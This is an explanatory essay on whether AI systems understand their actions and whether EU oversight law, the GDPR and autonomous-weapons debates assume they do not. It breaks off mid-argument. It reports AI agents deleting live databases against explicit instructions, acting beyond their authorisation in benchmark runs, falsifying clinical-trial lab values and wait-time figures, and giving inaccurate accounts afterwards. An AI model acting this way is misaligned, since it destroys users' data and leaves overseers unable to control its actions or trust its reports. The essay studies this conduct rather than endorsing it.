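# Whether AI systems understand their actions, and whether human-oversight rules assume that they do not

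## What oversight rules ask for, and what it means to understand an action

Human oversight means the arrangements that let a person monitor an AI system, interpret what it does, and override or stop it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such arrangements for high-risk systems, and many companies have similar policies. One natural rationale for these rules is that a machine does not understand what it is doing, so someone who does must supervise it. This idea, the non-understanding premise, can be true in one sense of "understand" and false in another, and a rule may depend on it heavily or not at all.

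Suppose a company asks an AI agent to clear an error that is holding up the month's invoices. The agent's login gives it access to most of the company's systems, but its written instructions forbid it to touch the customer database. The agent then deletes that database, and the error goes away.

An AI agent is an AI system, now usually built on a language model, that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains that, unlike a chatbot, an agent can search files, write code, use login keys and contact outside services, so a bad guess can do damage that a bad answer on a screen would not.

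The invoice agent is invented, but similar incidents have happened. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes, erasing the records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, erased the main database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the founder's account in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026). The data turned out to be recoverable in both cases. When users demanded an explanation, both agents produced text listing the instructions they had broken.

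### The forms of oversight

AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* describes three models of oversight that differ in the person's role. Bioliterate's *AI in Bio Explained* traces these models to ethics guidelines that the European Commission published in 2019.

Under "human-in-the-loop" oversight, a person must approve each action before the agent takes it, so the invoice agent's delete command waits for a yes. This is the strictest form of oversight and the most tiresome. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that the only alternative they tend to offer to constant requests is letting another AI component judge what is safe. Other approaches are common in the 21 research papers and open-source systems it also surveyed. Some users also turn off the requests themselves. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions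 without humans* describes a reviewer whose Muse agent, made by Meta, accepted a $600 offer for his keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address. He had expected a prompt before any sale, but then found that he had set the permission to "Always".

In "human-on-the-loop" oversight, the agent acts freely while a person monitors it and can intervene to halt it. However, the agent can act too quickly for the person to stop it. According to the accountancy body ICAEW, the founder of PocketOS was monitoring an AI agent when it deleted his data, but he could do nothing about it.

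The broadest form, "human-in-command", concerns whether and how an organisation uses the system. Someone at the invoicing company, for example, chose to give the agent a login that could reach the customer database. Replit responded to its own incident largely with decisions of this kind. It separated the databases that developers experiment on from the live ones, and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss but cannot change anything.

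These labels are imprecise. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military uses of AI, lists several further variants, including review after the event, and objects that people who say "in the loop" often fail to define which loop they mean. For example, a manager who approves the task "fix the invoices" is in the loop when the task is assigned, but not when the AI issues the delete command.

It also matters who or what decides that an action needs approval. The company can put a software lock on every delete command, which works whether or not the agent understands anything. Or it can rely on the agent to ask before doing anything sensitive, in which case oversight depends partly on the agent recognising when to ask. So some human oversight, as companies practise it today, already assumes that the agent has a little understanding. But agents often fail to ask. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026),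 a taxonomy of what goes wrong when people delegate work to agents, counted 276 cases of an agent taking a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without seeking permission, against 81 of an agent asking when it had no need to.

### Four senses of understanding

The question of whether the invoice agent understood what it was doing has at least four meanings, and the answer can depend on which one is meant.

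Predictive understanding means representing what an action is and what will probably follow from it, well enough to revise the prediction when the facts change. The last condition matters most. If the agent learns that a colleague copied the database an hour ago, its estimate of the loss should shrink to an hour of records. If it learns that the database is an empty rehearsal copy, the estimate should fall to nothing. A system that produces the sentence "deletion is irreversible" in all of these cases may have little more than a stock phrase.

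The PocketOS agent shows how a system can have general knowledge but lack knowledge of the case at hand. The agent later wrote that deleting a database volume was the most destructive action possible. In the same text, quoted at more length in Landymore's *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only a staging environment (a rehearsal copy) and had not checked. It added, "I didn't understand what I was doing before doing it." If that is right, the agent knew the general fact but not the particular one. But Landymore also warns that the story relies on the agent's diagnosis of itself. That is a reason for some caution, because a language model can compose a plausible confession from just an angry message and a log of a deletion. What an agent says after a deletion can also be wrong, as when Replit's agent told its user that he could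 not restore the data and he then restored it.

Whether an agent understood its situation at all should therefore be established separately from what it did. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misbehaving agents, borrows from fraud research the idea that wrongdoers rationalise their conduct, but notes that this idea assumes an actor who fully understands the situation. Agents sometimes miss the point of a scenario entirely, especially when the threat or opportunity appears only indirectly, so the benchmark scores the quality of their reasoning independently of their behaviour.

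Normative understanding is recognising that an action is permitted, forbidden or harmful. The invoice agent might predict the loss of the customer records exactly and still lack this understanding. It may never have opened the file that contained the prohibition, or it may have assumed that it was allowed to do anything its login let it do. That mistake is easy to make because in conventional software the access settings more or less are the permissions. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes technical permission as the platform not stopping you, and argues that an agent should keep to its assigned job even where the platform would let it do more.

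*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents keep to the job they are assigned. Its 286 tasks are built from 44 documented incidents and set in simulated workplaces, where the agent could always take the forbidden action but never needed it to complete the task. Four recent models were each run at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. In 19.2% of the runs, the agent did something its user had not authorised. More reasoning effort made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high).

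The paper also shows why the definition needs to mention "forbidden" and "harmful" separately. In its opening example, a user asks an agent which emails she might delete, and the agent deletes some itself. They were only promotions, so she lost nothing of value, but she never gave the agent permission to delete anything. On 91 matched pairs of tasks, the agents overstepped about as often when the act did direct harm (17.9%) as when it did not (20.8%), a difference that was not statistically significant. An agent could be good at recognising harm and poor at recognising the limits of its authority. Because the benchmark records only what the agents did, the 19.2% figure doesn't show how many of those that overstepped failed to see the limit and how many saw it and carried on.

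Reason-guided action is choosing or refusing an action because of what the system has recognised about it. In the invoice case, the agent may predict the loss, recognise that its instructions forbid the deletion, and delete the database anyway. It may also leave the database alone only because its login has expired, in which case nothing it recognised explains its good behaviour.

There is some evidence that models can recognise an action as wrong and still take it. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models in 40 scenarios where an honest approach would miss a performance target. In one, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial needs 50 eligible patients and finds 30. One model overwrote the laboratory values of the other 25 people in the file so they would pass screening. Across the benchmark,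 the share of runs with serious violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. When the researchers later asked models to assess their own conduct, the models often judged it unethical.

That is suggestive, but a judgement made after an action may not have been available before it. In its working text, the recruiting agent described the inconvenient values as likely "data entry errors", without evidence, which could be an excuse or simple confusion. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses a tighter design. It presents each scenario to the same model twice, in separate sessions, once asking which option a person in that position should choose, and once placing the model in the position and asking it to choose. In one scenario, a hospital administrator can report the true average emergency wait of 38 minutes, or enter 29 and secure a bonus that pays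 for three jobs, including her own. The small open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged the honest entry right, but when put in her place it entered the false figure in 20 of 32 attempts. Across the scenarios that passed the study's screening, it chose the option it had judged wrong about one time in five, and less often when the scenario left out the pressure.

Two details limit what one can conclude from this. First, only two of the five models in the main comparison showed the gap; the method detected none in the other three. Two of the five started from identical weights and differed only in their later training, yet only one of them showed the gap, so it seems to depend on that training. Second, the models could reason in writing before judging but had to act by giving a single letter. When Reblitz-Richardson let the models with the gap think about the stakes before acting, their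 choices moved back towards their judgements. A court or regulator might care a good deal whether these models knew better when they acted, or were able to know better but had no chance to work it out in time.

Anyone who claims that a system's actions are or are not "reason-guided" should also say which reasons they mean. The invoice agent probably did respond to recognising that deleting the database would clear the error, but the prohibition did not guide it.

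Conscious understanding is understanding accompanied by subjective experience. The invoice agent could have the other three kinds of understanding and still experience nothing when it deletes a database. The experiments above give no evidence either way, because they measure only choices and text. The agents' own words are also weak evidence. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked, and another agent, in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, blamed the loss on "my own carelessness". But a system trained on human writing will apologise in human terms whether or not it feels anything. Philosophers have argued about whether a machine could understand in any full sense since well before language models, most famously over John Searle's Chinese room.

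These senses are ordered for ease of explanation, and a system need not acquire them in that order. An agent might recognise from an explicit instruction that the customer database is off limits, yet not know that the command it is about to run will delete the database. It would then have a kind of normative understanding but lack the predictive understanding needed to apply it, which may be roughly what happened at PocketOS.

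### The overseer's understanding and the system's

Oversight laws often refer to understanding, and nearly always mean the human overseer's. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer can reliably reduce risk only with four things: the power to change the system's actions or their effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own conduct, and the intention to do the job properly. To have sufficient knowledge, the overseer must understand what the system is doing, what state it is in, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would do. Article 14 of the AI Act makes similar demands of people who oversee high-risk systems.

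The non-understanding premise concerns the system's understanding of its own actions, which can vary independently of the overseer's understanding. An engineer who writes a ten-line script to delete old records every night understands it completely, even though the script understands nothing in any of the four senses. At PocketOS, the overseer was unaware of at least one important fact. The agent had found a login token with authority over everything, and according to Landymore, nobody at the company had known that the token existed.

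An overseer's understanding of a system's action is easy to confuse with the system's own understanding of it, because the same material often serves as evidence for both. Many models write out a chain of thought, the text in which a model works out an answer or an action. An overseer reads it to learn what the system is about to do, while commentators quote it to show that the system knew what it was doing. The text may not fully reflect what drives the model, so it can mislead both. Better explanations would help the overseer of the invoice agent catch the deletion, but they would not improve the agent's own grasp of what a deletion is. An agent that understood deletion very well could still be impossible for its overseer to follow.

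### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

The law already has terms for what people have in mind when they act. Many offences require a mental state called mens rea, literally "guilty mind". Definitions vary between legal systems, but in outline, a person intends a result when their purpose is to bring it about. They act with knowledge of a result when they are practically certain that it will follow, whether or not they want it. They are reckless when they are aware of a serious risk and take it without good reason.

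Put a human engineer in the invoice agent's place. If she deletes the database to ruin the company, she intends the loss. If she deletes it to clear the error, well aware that the records will go, she has knowledge. If she suspects that it may be the live database and presses on without looking, she is reckless. (If the risk never crosses her mind and it should have, lawyers speak of negligence, which asks what a reasonable person would have noticed.)

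These terms mostly concern facts and results. Not knowing that the law forbids an act is usually no defense. So, of the four senses, the predictive one is closest to what lawyers mean by knowledge, and a system could have a lot of it with almost no normative understanding. Recklessness is harder to classify, because it is standardly defined as *consciously* disregarding a risk. With human defendants, there has been little reason to ask whether "consciously" requires subjective experience or only that the risk figured in the decision.

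### How a rule can relate to the premise

Suppose that after the deletion the company adopts a rule that no agent may delete live data unless a named engineer approves. The rule can relate in three ways to the claim that agents do not understand what they do.

An oversight policy may state its premise explicitly, for example by opening with the words "because AI systems cannot appreciate the consequences of their actions". Readers can then ask whether the claim is true, and in which sense, since "appreciate" could mean predict, recognise as bad, or feel.

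An oversight rule may not mention whether AI systems understand their actions, yet its justification may still depend on the premise that they don't. Suppose a company's only argument for its rule on deletions were that an engineer can tell when a deletion would be wrong and an agent cannot. Without that belief about normative understanding, the rule would have no justification. Some arguments for oversight rely on a weaker claim. Sterz and colleagues report a hope that people may be better than AI systems at bringing ethical considerations and social norms into a decision, which could be true even if the systems had some normative understanding. An argument based on this comparison weakens gradually as systems improve, whereas one that assumed they had no such understanding would fail as soon as they had some.

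Or the rule may make sense whether or not the system understands its actions. The company might want an engineer's approval because its customers should have a decision from someone they can hold to account, or because any single actor makes mistakes. Banks ask for a second signature on large transfers without assuming that the first signatory doesn't understand money. The 2019 European guidelines, in a passage that PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* quotes, base oversight on respect for human autonomy, which would still be a reason for oversight if a machine understood everything. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues describe the overseer's role as detecting malfunctions and violations of fundamental rights, and a system that understood its task perfectly might still produce either.

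A policy can also state the premise without depending on it. If a policy states that agents understand nothing but has three other good reasons behind it, a discovery that agents do understand would make the statement false but leave the duty justified. And because the premise comes in four versions, a rule may depend on one but not the others. The company's approval rule would hardly change if the agent had experiences. It might well change if the agent could reliably tell which deletions its instructions forbid and refrain from them for that reason.

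## How to tell whether an oversight law depends on the premise

Lawmakers rarely state what they think machines understand, although some weapons rules give lack of understanding as a reason for human control, and some American state legislators have moved to declare AI non-sentient. For most oversight rules, a reader has to work out from the rule's purposes whether it depends on the premise. Four steps are usually enough to do this.

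1. Find any statement about the machine's nature. Look in the definitions, the preamble and any official explanation, as well as in the duties themselves. Separate claims about what AI is from claims about what people should do with it.
2. Identify the rule's purposes. Start with those the drafters state, then add any that a clause plainly serves even though nobody wrote them down.
3. Suppose that the system does understand what it is doing. Do this once for each of the four senses.
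4. Ask of each purpose whether it survives. It may be untouched, weaker or gone, and occasionally it becomes more pressing.

A system that understands its actions can still be wrong, so at the last step it helps to ask whether organisations impose the same duty on competent people, as banks do when they require a second signature. If they do, a lack of understanding cannot be the whole reason for the duty.

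Albert and Brown (2024), in *Beyond the Iudex Threshold*, argue that a human overseer should act as the conscience of a machine that learns. They write that machines "do not have ethical sensibilities or the ability to internalize social norms", and that oversight should keep machine judgments within the law and social norms. Supposing that machines have predictive understanding does not change this argument, because Albert and Brown already grant that machines gain a good deal of knowledge from training. But if a system recognised the relevant norms and reliably acted on them, it would have the conscience that the human was there to supply. So this purpose for oversight fairly clearly depends on the premise in the normative sense and on the absence of reason-guided action.

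Even Albert and Brown's case does not depend entirely on the premise. They also argue that nobody can program in advance every rule a machine might need, and they would ask for little oversight of self-driving cars, which they think are unlikely to decide anything outside their original programming. Self-driving cars have no more conscience than chatbots, so part of the case must rest on how unpredictable a system is. That part would still hold if machines turned out to have moral understanding.

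### The AI Act's definition and recitals

The obvious place to look for a statement about the nature of AI in the EU's AI Act is the definition in Article 3(1). The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The definition does not mention comprehension. Recital 12 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) adds that inference goes beyond basic data processing by "enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". Taken literally, this wording attributes reasoning to machines, which is nearly the opposite of the premise that they do not understand their actions.

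However, it would be a mistake to rely on that word. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that the Act's definition of AI need not match the one computer scientists use. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) warn against applying the definition mechanically. Article 3(1)lays down which systems the Act covers, so it is unlikely to include a claim about whether those systems have minds.

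The definition's exclusions are more informative. Recital 12 excludes software that only executes rules written by people, so a script that deletes old records every night is outside the Act, although it understands nothing. The legislators seem to have been worried about systems whose behaviour nobody fully specified. If they had been worried mainly about machines that don't understand, they would have covered the script first.

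The oversight duty applies to high-risk systems, and whether a system counts as high-risk depends on what people use it for, not on what it understands. The list includes hiring, credit scoring, border control and the courts, as well as the safety components of certain regulated products. The invoice agent that deleted the customer database would probably not qualify, no matter how little it understood. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

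The recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of a European law, need more care because courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own. In recital 6, the legislators write that AI "should serve as a tool for people", with human well-being as its ultimate aim. They repeat the idea in recital 27, which includes the principle of human agency and oversight from the 2019 ethics guidelines. Under that principle, AI is a tool that serves people, respects their dignity and autonomy, and remains under appropriate human control.

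Both recitals concern how people ought to develop and use AI, even though the word "tool" can suggest that AI, like a hammer, understands nothing. A system that predicted and evaluated its own actions well could still serve people's ends, and would probably serve them better. Only conscious understanding causes real difficulty, because some people would object to using a being with experiences as a mere tool. That objection would be on the system's behalf, and would not show that anyone could safely stop supervising it.

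Recital 61, which covers AI that helps courts research facts and apply the law, comes closer to the premise. It allows such tools to support judges, but says "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". It treats these systems as high-risk because of possible bias, error and opacity, and the effect on the right to a fair trial, but it gives no separate reason for reserving the final decision to humans. That requirement has no time limit and no exception for a system that proves accurate.

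The wording allows two readings. If the reservation rests on bias, error and opacity, an accurate and transparent system would weaken the case for it. If it rests on a belief that judging people takes an understanding that machines lack, it depends on the premise. Article 14, which contains the oversight duties, does not repeat the reservation.

### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 does not yet apply. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, apply from 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these dates from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively, citing late technical standards and late preparations by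 national authorities. It does not give doubts about oversight as a reason, and the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* marks no change to the article's wording.

Take a system that ranks job applicants, which counts as high-risk, and suppose that it understands what it is doing.

Article 14(1) requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that "natural persons" can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It does not explain why the overseers must be human. Article 14(2) gives the aim of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in intended use and foreseeable misuse, particularly where those risks persist despite the Act's other requirements. Article 3(2) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, without reference to whether the system understands the harm.

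The law's aim would still apply if the ranking system understood its actions, as long as some risk remained for the overseer to deal with. A system that could predict that a criterion would exclude most applicants with disabilities, recognise that as discrimination, and drop the criterion for that reason would be less likely to cause harm. But it might still work from false records, or an employer might use its rankings for a job they were never meant for. Conscious understanding makes no obvious difference to the aim, since an applicant who unfairly loses a job is harmed whether or not the system felt anything.

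Under Article 14(3), a discovery about whether AI systems understand their actions could change what the law requires without any amendment. The article requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use. A provider with good evidence that its system recognises and avoids discrimination could argue for lighter measures. But companies tend to give capable systems more autonomy, which calls for stronger oversight, so a system that understood more might end up with more supervision.

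Article 14(4) lists, in five parts, what overseers must be in a position to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Under (a), they must properly understand the system's capacities and limitations and be able to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. This duty concerns the human's understanding. If the system also had some understanding, that would be one more capacity for the overseer to know about, so the duty would, if anything, grow.

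Under (b), overseers must remain aware of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they find little in the legislative history to explain why the Act names no other. They do quote a European Parliament opinion warning that AI's capabilities may lead people to trust it more than their own judgment. On that account, the danger comes from how impressive the machine is. A hiring system that understood discrimination would impress people more, and its remaining mistakes would be harder to spot.

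Clause (c) requires that overseers can interpret the output correctly, which matters regardless of what produced it. Clause (d) lets the overseer decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output, without having to show that the system was wrong. If the only purpose were to reduce errors, this would be a strange power to give someone whose judgment was worse than the machine's. It makes more sense as a decision about who has authority. Someone could defend that decision without any view on machine understanding, or on the ground that only a human can really judge.

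Clause (e) requires a stop button or similar means of halting the system in a safe state. Recital 73 adds that, where appropriate, a system should have built-in constraints it cannot override and should respond to its human operator. A drafter who assumed that machines understand nothing could still want these requirements, because a conveyor belt needs a stop button too. But a constraint that a system "cannot override" is most needed where the system might find a way around an ordinary one, which would require some predictive understanding.

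Article 14(5) applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If the rule existed because humans understand and machines do not, one human would be enough. The reason given in Recital 73 is that an incorrect match has serious consequences, and a second person helps prevent one because people also make mistakes. The requirement also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Asylum seekers have as much at stake in being judged by a human as anyone, so the clause is hard to read as expressing a principle that people are owed such judgment.

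### Automated decisions under the GDPR

A hiring system must also follow an older rule, because recital 10 of the AI Act preserves people's existing rights over automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is a website that rejects a loan application with no human involved.

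The legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto note in *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the right has many exceptions. Automated decisions are lawful if they are necessary for a contract, if the person gives explicit consent, or if EU or national law authorises them. Safeguards apply in all three cases, and in the contract and consent cases they must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

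The rule descends from France's 1978 data protection law, passed when the machines it covered were filing systems and simple scoring programs. The law barred courts from basing any decision that involved assessing a person's conduct on automated processing that profiled the person or their personality. Administrators and private bodies could use such processing for these decisions, but could not rely on it alone. The EU's 1995 data protection directive extended a version of this second rule across Europe, and the GDPR later replaced the directive.

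The French wording comes closer to the premise than anything else in this history. It singles out the assessment of human conduct and is strictest with courts, which suggests that judging people is a task for people. But it may also reflect a worry about profiles. A judge who sentences someone based on a personality type, without looking at what that person did, has wronged them even if a psychologist compiled the profile by hand.

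Article 22 does not describe the nature of the machine. "Automated processing" covers a formula in a spreadsheet as well as a language model, so the same right applies to systems that plainly understand nothing and to systems whose understanding is disputed. The article's purposes therefore have to be found in other sources. Explaining its draft of the directive in 1992, the European Commission warned that a machine's result looks objective and incontrovertible, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, cites opacity, bias and discrimination, and adds that people may not know a decision about them was automated, which gives whoever runs the system power over them.

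Suppose a bank's lending system understands all this in the first three senses. It predicts how a refusal will affect the applicant, recognises unfair criteria, and declines to use them. This reduces the worry about discrimination, but the applicant would still want to know who decided and to be able to contest the result, as people do when a human loan officer turns them down. The imbalance of power between bank and customer would also remain.

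The exceptions are some evidence that the legislators did not think machines incapable of judging people. If they had, it would be odd to let a contract or a customer's consent make a machine's judgment acceptable. This isn't conclusive, since the law lets people consent to many things that carry real dangers, such as surgery. But it does suggest that the legislators saw automated decisions as something to regulate, which is a weaker position than believing that machines cannot judge at all.

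The leading case on Article 22 supports the same conclusion. SCHUFA is a German agency that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights it gave to different factors, calling them a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that the lenders made the decisions.

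In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected that argument. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in the law's protection, because the lender making the formal decision couldn't explain the score and the agency that could explain it would owe the customer nothing under Article 22.

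The Court considered which step in practice fixed the outcome and whether the customer could hold someone to account for it, not what the scoring system understood. The possibility that a person at the bank might sign off the refusal did not help SCHUFA, even though such a person has understanding in all four senses. The same reasoning would apply if the system understood credit risk as well as any banker, because the customer would face the same gap in accountability.

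### Four reasons for oversight

Oversight serves four purposes in these texts and in most arguments for it: catching errors, keeping someone answerable, keeping control of the system, and honouring a person's claim to be judged by a human. Some of these depend on the premise much more than others.

Among the purposes of oversight, catching errors depends on the premise least often, because an independent check is useful whenever the checker and the system make different mistakes. The premise matters when people claim that a human is a better checker. Crootof and colleagues, whom Albert and Brown cite, distinguish correcting plain errors, correcting for the particular situation and correcting bias. A second calculation can catch a plain error, but correcting for the situation often requires understanding why a case is unlike the others. Sterz and colleagues report a hope that humans are better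 at such unusual cases. This compares humans with AI systems on understanding in the predictive and normative senses, and humans could be better at medical referrals but not at parking fines. Whether human overseers actually catch many errors is a separate question.

Rules that keep a person answerable for an AI system's actions assume something about the system, but mostly not that it fails to understand what it does. A person who has been harmed may want an explanation, an apology, compensation, or someone to lose their licence. A system that fully understood its actions could perhaps give the explanation, but unless the law changed, it would own nothing to pay compensation with and hold no licence to lose. Employers answer for employees who understand their work very well, so a supervisor is not normally excused because whoever acted understood what they were doing. The premise that AI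 systems do not understand their actions matters more to a further argument, that a machine cannot itself deserve blame. The relevant senses of understanding in that argument are normative understanding and reason-guided action.

Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer who meets their conditions of power, knowledge and self-control is also morally responsible for what follows. If that is right, a company cannot make someone answerable just by naming them on a form. An overseer who could not have known about the problem or stopped it cannot fairly be blamed. This argument concerns the overseer's powers and knowledge, and does not depend on the premise.

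Of the reasons for human oversight, the need to keep control of the system is the one least weakened if AI systems understand their actions. In recital 12, the legislators note that an AI system's objectives may differ from the purpose its provider intended. A system that pursues the wrong objective is more dangerous if it understands its surroundings, because it can use that understanding to achieve the objective. Understanding norms isn't enough to make it safe, since a system can recognise a prohibition and still break it. Good evidence that the system is guided by reasons people would endorse, even when nobody is watching, would weaken the case for control.

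### The claim to a human judge

People who defend a right to be judged by a human often say that a machine cannot empathise with the person in front of it, and that someone whose life is at stake deserves to be understood. Of the four reasons, this one depends most on the premise. But "empathise" and "understood" are at least as ambiguous as "understand".

Suppose a tenant faces eviction for unpaid rent, and the court has a system that reaches the right result as often as a good judge. The tenant still wants a human to decide, and she might have any of several reasons.

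She may fear that the system will miss what matters about her case. She fell behind because she was nursing her mother, and she has just started a new job. To weigh this properly, the decision-maker has to predict what an eviction would do to her, recognise that caring for a parent counts in her favour, and let that affect the outcome where the law allows. A system could do all of this without experiencing anything. This can be partly tested by changing the facts and seeing whether the decision changes for the right reasons. This version of her claim fails if the system passes the test.

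She may say instead that the system does not know what it is like to lose a home. On this version of the claim, only conscious understanding counts. The usual reply is that most judges have never been evicted either, and that no appeal court overturns a correct judgment because the judge felt nothing. A defender can answer that judges have at least been afraid and ashamed, so they can imagine what losing a home is like, and that the law can rely on this common human capacity without checking whether each judge uses it. That seems a fair answer, but it means the claim rests on a fact about machines that behaviour can't easily establish. However well systems do on tests of moral judgment, someone who holds this version has no reason to give it up.

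Mercy raises the same difficulty. Albert and Brown observe that people routinely show mercy and forgiveness, and that the law leaves room for judges to do so. Normative understanding and reason-guided action are enough for mercy if it means sparing someone a penalty for good reasons related to their circumstances, but not if it also requires the merciful person to give something up or to act from fellow feeling.

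Or she may want to be heard. The GDPR's right to give one's point of view serves something like this wish. A system that responds to reasons can hear her if being heard means that what she says can change the decision, but if it means being acknowledged by another person, she needs someone who is aware of her. A hearing before a machine may also feel worthless to her because she believes, perhaps wrongly, that it understands nothing. A court has to keep the public's confidence, so it might have good reason to retain human judges while that belief is widespread. The rule would then depend on what people think about machines, and might remain for decades after the premise stopped being true.

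Finally, her claim may not depend on what the judge understands. A retired judge from another country could have empathy, experience and a complete grasp of her situation, and still have no authority to decide whether she keeps her home. Her own judges hold office under a constitution, live under the laws they apply, and could one day appear in court as tenants or defendants. Juries rest on a similar idea, since courts choose jurors because they are fellow citizens, not for any special insight. Someone who takes this view can accept that a machine understands in all four senses and still refuse to be judged by it. They would have to say what would make a machine a fellow member of the community, which is a political question.

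To find out which version of the objection a person holds, one can ask them to imagine that the system has every kind of understanding except experience, and then that it has experience too. If the objection disappears before experience is added, it was about a lack of predictive understanding, normative understanding or reason-guided action. If it disappears only once experience is added, it was about a lack of consciousness. If it remains, it is about something like authority or equal standing.

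There is little sign of this claim in current law. Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 mentions empathy. A loan officer who never meets the applicant could provide the human intervention that Article 22 secures. Recital 61 is compatible with any of the versions above, and the French rule of 1978 perhaps with more than one, but the drafters did not choose between them in either case.

### Two readings of the European rules

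In their Verfassungsblog essay, Schwemer and Koivisto argue that a naive assumption of human exceptionalism "silently underpins" EU technology law. They argue that legislators trust other humans and find machines unknowable and unpredictable, so they put a person in the loop without examining closely enough what that person achieves. In their view, Article 14 assumes that overseers have almost superhuman abilities to monitor, interpret and intervene. They worry that such rules may entrench bad practices because humans carry them out, and may overlook cases where well-designed automation would do better.

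Much supports this reading. The same remedy recurs in the AI Act, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. Schwemer and Koivisto also cite the Court of Justice's view that safeguards are all the more necessary when an automated process interferes with fundamental rights, which makes automation itself a reason for suspicion. The language of the AI Act's recitals also matters. Krištofík argues that because the EU presents the Act as human-centric, people should take that into account when they evaluate it.

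The rival reading is that these laws regulate risk and do not address machine minds. The operative text supports this reading, since Article 14(2) of the AI Act states the aim of oversight as reducing risk. In recital 26, the legislators also commit to fitting the rules to the intensity and scope of the risks. Nor does the Act treat humans as especially reliable. It warns overseers about their own automation bias and requires two of them for biometric matches. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform may automate its first decision to remove a post and must involve qualified staff only if the user complains. Legislators who thought that machines could not judge content would hardly have left human review until after a complaint, so the arrangement looks more like a way to give people someone to complain to.

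The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Schwemer and Koivisto describe humans as flawed "in a familiar and foreseeable way" and argue that legislators prefer the familiar. That preference concerns how well people understand machines and doesn't require any belief about how well machines understand what they do. The critique could therefore be entirely right about EU law even if the law doesn't assume that machines lack understanding. The risk reading seems to fit Article 14 better, although it fits the overseer's unexplained power to override in 14(4)(d) less well than the other clauses. The exceptionalist reading fits recital 61 and the French predecessor of Article 22 about as well as the risk reading does.

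The risk reading does not easily explain why the overseer must be human. Suppose a second AI system, built by a different company, caught more of the hiring tool's mistakes than any person could. If risk were all that mattered, a regulator should be willing to let that system take over, yet Article 14(1) would still require that natural persons be able to oversee the tool. The second system might share the first one's blind spots, but that is an empirical claim and could be false. Schwemer and Koivisto suggest a reason that does not depend on it when they ask whether the real problem is the difficulty of regulating non-human entities without human intermediaries. A regulator can train, question and fine a person. If that is why Article 14 requires one, the reason would still apply even if both systems understood everything they did.

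## Weapons rules, where lack of understanding is given as a reason

People debating autonomous weapons tend to say openly what they think machines understand, which European lawmakers left readers to infer. These weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Christof Heyns (2013), the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, asked states to pause work on such weapons. He wrote that decisions over life and death in war may require compassion and intuition, which humans at least might have, "whereas robots definitely do not". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021) went further, maintaining in its position on autonomous weapons that humans have moral agency and that machines and software do not, however sophisticated a weapon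 becomes.

Governments have been much slower to put claims like these into the rules themselves.

### From judgment to a human decision

Suppose a commander sends a drone to hunt enemy soldiers in a wood, and it finds a man lying beside a rifle. He may be waiting in ambush, or he may be too badly wounded to fight, in which case the law of war forbids attacking him. Heyns and the Red Cross both want a human to decide whether to attack.

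1. Killing someone in war requires a judgment about that person and about what the death would achieve.
2. A machine cannot make that judgment.
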